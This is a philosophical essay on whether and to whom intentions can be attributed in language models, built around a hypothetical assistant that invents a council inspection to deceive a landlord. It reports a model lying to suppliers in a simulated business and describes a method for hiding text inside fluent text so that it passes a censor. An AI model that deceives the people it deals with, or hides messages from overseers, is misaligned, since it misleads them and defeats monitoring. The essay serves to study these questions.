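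A model can preserve something about how New Yorkers use names without copying whole texts as a photocopier does. It does this when it combines "Jackson Heights", "the F train" and "West 4th Street" into a new sentence, and a stranger who takes the names in their usual sense arrives at the university. The ants' trail preserves nothing of this kind, so calling both pretence leaves out the difference that most needs explaining. This doesn't give the model an intention. The landlord could read an English sentence that means someone would like a new boiler, and still have to find out whether anybody has asked him for one.

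## To whom or what an intention could be attributed, and on what evidence

Suppose a tenant lets an AI assistant negotiate with her landlord by email. It writes, "The council inspected the flat on Monday." There was no inspection, and when the landlord finds out, he complains that the model meant to deceive him.

"The model" could refer to the network, which also writes for millions of other people, to the assistant character who signed the emails, or to whatever took part in this one conversation. The deceit might also be attributed to the tenant, if she told the assistant to invent an inspection, or to the developer, if the company trained the model to win negotiations by any means. The landlord could be right about only one of these.

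### The network and its characters

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, so we attribute the wrong answers to the student, not to physics. Janus calls the network a simulator and attributes goals to the characters in its text. A base model would write the landlord's emails as readily as the assistant's, and it might make the assistant's scheme fail because such schemes often fail in stories.

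Janus argues against treating the network as an agent that only cares about playing roles or predicting text. We would expect such an agent to try to make its text easier to predict, and to resist being shut down so that it could go on predicting. Pretraining doesn't reward either behavior, because the training program never evaluates what the network's own output leads to. The argument is persuasive for base models but weaker for assistants, since post-training does reward models for replies they generated.

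Janus thinks the landlord's complaint is false if it is about the network but could be true if it is about the character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, are more cautious. They think a chatbot doesn't literally have beliefs or intentions but plays characters who do. If a network trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup says that France are the champions, it is playing a truthful person whose knowledge stops in 2018. They would say the assistant played someone who meant to deceive the landlord.

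The network need not have settled on a character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and keeps it in mind throughout. A chatbot can answer every question consistently without having picked an object. If the player regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes private notes could record an object first. They limit their account to base models and allow that further training may blur the distinction between the network and its characters.

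Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a network learns to write many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel. On their account, "the Assistant meant to deceive" could be true, and it would help the landlord predict the next email.

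Their evidence includes experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Models trained on the same code did not become malicious in general when the prompts were changed so that the user asked for insecure code. This makes sense if training changes what kind of character the Assistant is, since someone who inserts security flaws unasked may well be malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions.

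Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has goals. One extreme possibility is that the Assistant is a mask used by an alien agent, which AI researchers call a "shoggoth". The opposite extreme is that the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. In between, the network might learn to switch to whichever character keeps users talking, although no character has that aim. If something like this happened in the negotiation, the system could be directed at misleading the landlord even though no character intended it.

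Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between one of Claude's most preferred tasks, a probability puzzle, and one of its least preferred, helping to poison a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. It showed a similar bias across 50 versions of the message, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect the words the model writes for the user. That could mean the network itself has preferences, or only that training on the Assistant's lines also changed how it writes the user's. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle the question.

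### One conversation or many

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to something tied to a particular conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains the reasoning. A company may process one message on one machine and the next on another, so if the landlord's correspondent were a piece of hardware, the landlord would have had several correspondents. Identifying the correspondent with the model as it runs on this conversation, on whatever machine, avoids that problem, but some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through. Chalmers therefore proposes the thread, a series of such runs in which each continues the conversation from the one before. *Where is the Mind?* favors counting a new individual whenever the model changes.

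The difference matters if the standard model invents the inspection on Tuesday and the reasoning model adds on Wednesday that the inspector found a leak. If the thread is the individual, it lied and then embellished the lie. If there were two individuals, the second may have sincerely believed what the first wrote, since a model receives earlier words in the same form whoever produced them.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this scattered processing rules out any lasting mind behind the character. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares Chalmers's thread with Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is overlapping links of memory, intention and character, whatever causes them. Birch anticipates this reply and rejects it. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the idea that characters can have minds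 against Birch's view that users merely project minds onto them.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out experience. But the mechanics matter for the landlord's complaint, because keeping up a lie from Tuesday to Wednesday requires some connection between the two days, whether or not the liar feels anything.

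Chalmers describes the thing in the conversation as a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix means that we can interpret its behaviour in these terms, whether or not it really has those states. In these terms, the thread may have quasi-intended to deceive the landlord.

### What a pattern of behaviour can show

Dennett says we can predict what something will do from its physical make-up, from what it is designed to do, or from what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do in its position. He calls the second method the design stance and the third the intentional stance, and argues that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) notes that people who call a model a next-token predictor are taking the design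 stance. For Dennett, that description can be correct even if the model also has beliefs and desires.

Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism, and Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied it to ChatGPT. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* contains a good test case, although it denies that the model literally intends anything. Someone prompts a base model to sell cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows a car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. A good swindler will lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. If the model does the same, an intention to overcharge explains why its lies change with the buyer, whereas ignorance about the car does not.

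Shanahan and colleagues also suggest regenerating an answer many times. A model that is making things up will give widely different answers, while one with wrong information in its weights will keep giving the same wrong answer. A deceptive model may also give any one person consistent answers, but its answers will differ between people depending on what they know.

The same test could apply to the email to the landlord. If one version mentions a council inspection, another a solicitor and a third an engineer's report, the model is probably inventing details to fill out a complaint. If every version says the council came on Monday, someone may have put a mistaken note in the model's files. If the model mentions the council only to landlords who can't check, deception is the better explanation.

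*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models. It holds that we should give up these attributions if contrary evidence appears, and that we should be more careful about attributing consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and say the evidence is not decisive.

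Behaviour can also help identify who or what has the belief or intention. A commenter on the pauldfr blog suspects that people talk of role play because they mistakenly look for one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation has its own. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested a similar idea on Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, by checking whether evidence about a model's beliefs after it had written one piece of reasoning helped predict its behaviour after it had written another. This evidence usually helped, so separate runs of the same model tended to share beliefs.

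It therefore makes sense to say that a model believes Paris is the capital of France, whichever conversation it is in. An intention to deceive this landlord about this flat can't be attributed to the model in the same way, because the weights contain nothing about him. At most, the network has a general tendency to lie in negotiations. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers to lower its costs when researchers had it run a simulated business to maximize profit. Each lie belongs to the conversation in which it was told, even if the tendency to lie belongs to the model or its Assistant character.

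### Whether it would have written the sentence anyway

An interpretation can fit what a model did without explaining why the model did it. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a more exact test for intention. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of their action if, had that outcome been guaranteed whatever they did, another action would have been at least as good. In that case, the outcome was part of their reason for choosing as they did.

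Suppose that the assistant values a new boiler at 10 and counts writing a falsehood as a cost of 1. The landlord will replace the boiler with a probability of 0.8 if he believes that the council has inspected the flat, and 0.3 if he doesn't. If he believes whatever he reads, the values of the two possible emails are:

with the false sentence: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

without it: 0.3 × 10 = 3

The assistant includes the sentence. Now suppose that the landlord already has the false belief and will keep it whatever the email says:

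with the false sentence: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

without it: 0.8 × 10 = 8

The assistant would now leave the sentence out, so it had included the sentence to give the landlord that belief. It would also leave the sentence out if a new boiler were guaranteed, since the email would be worth 10 without it and 9 with it. The false belief was therefore a means to getting the boiler. Suppose the email also makes the landlord angry with the council, which doesn't matter to the assistant. Guaranteeing his anger wouldn't change the comparison of 7 with 3, so the anger was only a side effect. Bratman draws the same distinction between what people intend and what they merely expect.

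If the landlord would never believe the false sentence about the inspection, the email would be worth 2 with it and 3 without it, so the assistant would again tell the truth.

Nobody can look up such values in a language model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) adapted the definition so that researchers can infer intentions from changes in a system's behaviour, and applied it to language models. In the landlord's case, researchers could run the negotiation 100 times with notes saying that he knows nothing about the council, and another 100 times with notes saying that he wrongly believes the council has inspected the flat. If the false sentence appeared in 60 emails in the first set and five in the second, that would be good evidence that it was there to mislead him. If it appeared in 60 and 58, it would look more like a phrase the model puts in any complaint about a boiler.

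The notes would have to make clear that the landlord is mistaken, or the model might infer from his belief that an inspection took place. The model must also have the information that there was no inspection, because someone who passes on a falsehood she believes intends to inform people, not to deceive them.

This test is stricter than asking whether an intention fits the behaviour, but it doesn't identify who had the intention. A network that only predicts what a swindler would write will also drop the lie when it no longer serves the swindler's purpose, because real swindlers would drop it. Similarly, a novelist can revise a con man's letters to fit a new plot without trying to cheat anyone. So the result could show that the assistant character had the intention without showing that the network did.

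The landlord, however, is a real person. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, someone who lost money to it would take little comfort in knowing that it was only playing a role. To prevent the next fraud, it may be enough to know that the character reliably lies when lying is to its advantage. Whether the intention belonged to the character or the network matters more when we ask if changing the character would remove the danger, because if the network had aims of its own, it might pursue them through an apparently honest Assistant.

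### Finding the goal that caused the words

Researchers can look inside a model for this kind of aim. They would need to find a representation of the landlord's false belief as something to bring about, and show that suppressing it removes the false sentence but not the argument for a new boiler in the rest of the email. Researchers did something similar for a single word in the experiments with planned rhymes. Finding information about the landlord's beliefs wouldn't be enough, since models can represent aims and beliefs that they don't act on.

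Marks and colleagues describe work on character traits in which researchers trained GPT-4o on narrowly bad behaviour and it became malicious more generally. The researchers found the feature in its activations that most strongly controlled the change, and could increase or reduce the malice by adjusting it. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This is causal evidence about what produces the words, and it supports the idea that the Assistant is built from the same materials as other characters. But a malicious trait isn't an intention to mislead a particular person about a particular inspection.

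*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that to identify a belief, a desire or an intention, researchers need evidence from behaviour as well as an internal state that plays the matching role. For example, a representation of the landlord believing in the inspection might be the assistant's goal, a forecast of how he will react, or a record of what he has already said. To tell these apart, researchers would have to see how the emails change when the landlord's situation changes, as in the test with two sets of notes.

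### A recipe that hides a political attack

A false sentence can also have nothing to do with what a character believes or wants. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature. But the author could also be using the digits to send readers a coded message. In October 2025, Norelli and Bronstein published a method for writing such messages in which the code determines every word.

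Their method starts with a text to hide, such as an attack on Julius Caesar that begins "The current government has repeatedly failed". A language model ranks the possible tokens at each position by probability, and software records the rank of the actual token. For these six words the ranks are 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The sender then gives the model a secret prompt, here one introducing a recipe for roast boar, and has the software pick the token with the recorded rank at each step. The result begins "How lovely served with sweet roasted" and goes on to discuss garlic and mint sauce. Anyone with the same model and the secret prompt can reverse the process and recover the attack word for word.

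The hidden text and the visible text have the same number of tokens. A different prompt turned the same attack on Caesar into a speech praising him. The method works because a good model ranks most words in ordinary prose highly, and high ranks usually produce reasonable words in the new text too. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random string of characters, the ranks were low and the recipe became nonsense.

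They measured how plausible a text was by the probability that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, gave to the whole text. They compared 1,000 real Reddit posts, cut to 85 tokens each, with 300 texts hiding three of those posts. The probabilities of the 300 texts all fell within the range of the real posts, though these texts were usually less probable than the posts they hid.

Someone who reads only the speech will naturally take its writer for an admirer of Caesar. Someone who applies the intentional stance after watching the sender for longer will reach a different answer, because the sender is as willing to send a recipe as a eulogy but never changes the hidden attack. The case therefore does not refute interpretationism, provided that the interpreter can observe more of the sender's behaviour than one text.

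Under the causal test, the intention is also the sender's. If the attack had already reached its readers by another route, the sender would have had no reason to produce the speech. But the sender would still have needed the speech as a disguise even if the public were certain to admire Caesar anyway. So the sender intended to get an attack past the censor and to its readers, not to win anyone over to Caesar. The model had no part in this intention, because the software imposed the ranks from outside and the model would have ranked the tokens the same way if there had been no hidden message.

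The evidence from inside the model is more mixed. The prompt about Caesar's noble deeds presumably shapes the model's activations so that words of praise rank highly and cooking terms don't. The hidden text then determines which of the ranked words appears. If the model has anything like an aim, it might be to praise Caesar, but the model can't choose one word over another to serve that aim.

Norelli and Bronstein compare this method with *La Disparition*, a novel that Georges Perec wrote without the letter "e". Perec could choose among countless sentences without an "e" and reject those that didn't suit the story, though some readers doubt that he meant what the book says, since he might only have been obeying the rule. The method leaves the model no such choice, because it allows exactly one token at each step once the model, the prompt and the hidden text are fixed.

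The paper also argues that ordinary language models are in much the same position, because they have to adapt to whatever token random sampling produces. Its own figures are evidence against this. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 8B gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, so ordinary sampling will nearly always pick it. The hidden-text method picks it only if the next rank is 1, as it was for about 40% of tokens in an article from The Economist. Over ten words this predictable, sampling at 95% would pick the model's first choice every time in about 60% of cases, while the hidden-text method would do so in about one case in 10,000, if each rank were independent of the others.

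Norelli and Bronstein are right that fluent writing no longer shows that its words were chosen for their meaning. But their method is a poor guide to whether an assistant's words are chosen that way, because it removes the connection between meaning and word choice that the causal and internal tests are meant to detect.

### Who can answer for the words

People also call someone the author of a text because she can answer for it. She can give her reasons, correct the text, and take the blame if it is false. Answering for a text and intending its words often go together, but not always. A minister answers for a speech that an aide wrote, and a child may intend a lie without being held legally liable for it.

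An assistant can do some of this. If the landlord asks why it mentioned the council, it can give a reason, though perhaps one made up afterwards, as people also do. It can withdraw the sentence and apologise. It is much harder to see how it could take the blame, since it has no money to pay damages and may not remember the exchange in its next conversation. Better memory would solve only part of the problem, because other people would also have to accept the assistant as someone they can hold responsible.

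Publishing ethics bodies and US copyright law currently don't recognize AI systems as authors, for different reasons. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises academic journals, says AI tools don't qualify because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors excludes chatbots on similar grounds and holds human authors responsible for anything a chatbot contributed. US copyright law instead requires human creativity. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused to let the computer scientist Stephen Thaler register copyright in a picture with a machine listed as its only author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The US Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that prompts alone generally don't give users enough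 control to make them authors of the output, although they can hold copyright in what they write, select or arrange themselves.

Someone who generates an article from a short prompt may therefore be held responsible for every mistake in it without owning the copyright. The rules on responsibility and copyright don't depend on whether the model intended anything, so they aren't evidence that it had no intention.

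People can also use a model to avoid responsibility for what they do. Norelli and Bronstein imagine a company that wants to give customers forbidden advice, such as how to tamper with a gas meter. It hides the advice in a harmless reply, and the customer recovers it with an open model on a laptop. The company could argue that the customer's own model wrote the advice and that the customer merely had an unusual way of choosing tokens. The open model did produce every word, but if the company had hidden a cake recipe instead, the customer would have received that. The company chose the advice and arranged its delivery, so it should be held responsible, along with the customer who asked.

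The landlord's case is less clear. If the tenant read the sentence about the council, knew it was false and sent it anyway, she lied to him, whatever was happening in the model. If the assistant sent the email without showing her, she didn't lie, but she let it write in her name, and he can reasonably expect her to correct the false claim. The developer may share the blame if it knew that the model tended to make false claims in negotiations and sold it for use in them without a warning. All three judgements would stand even if the assistant had meant to deceive him.
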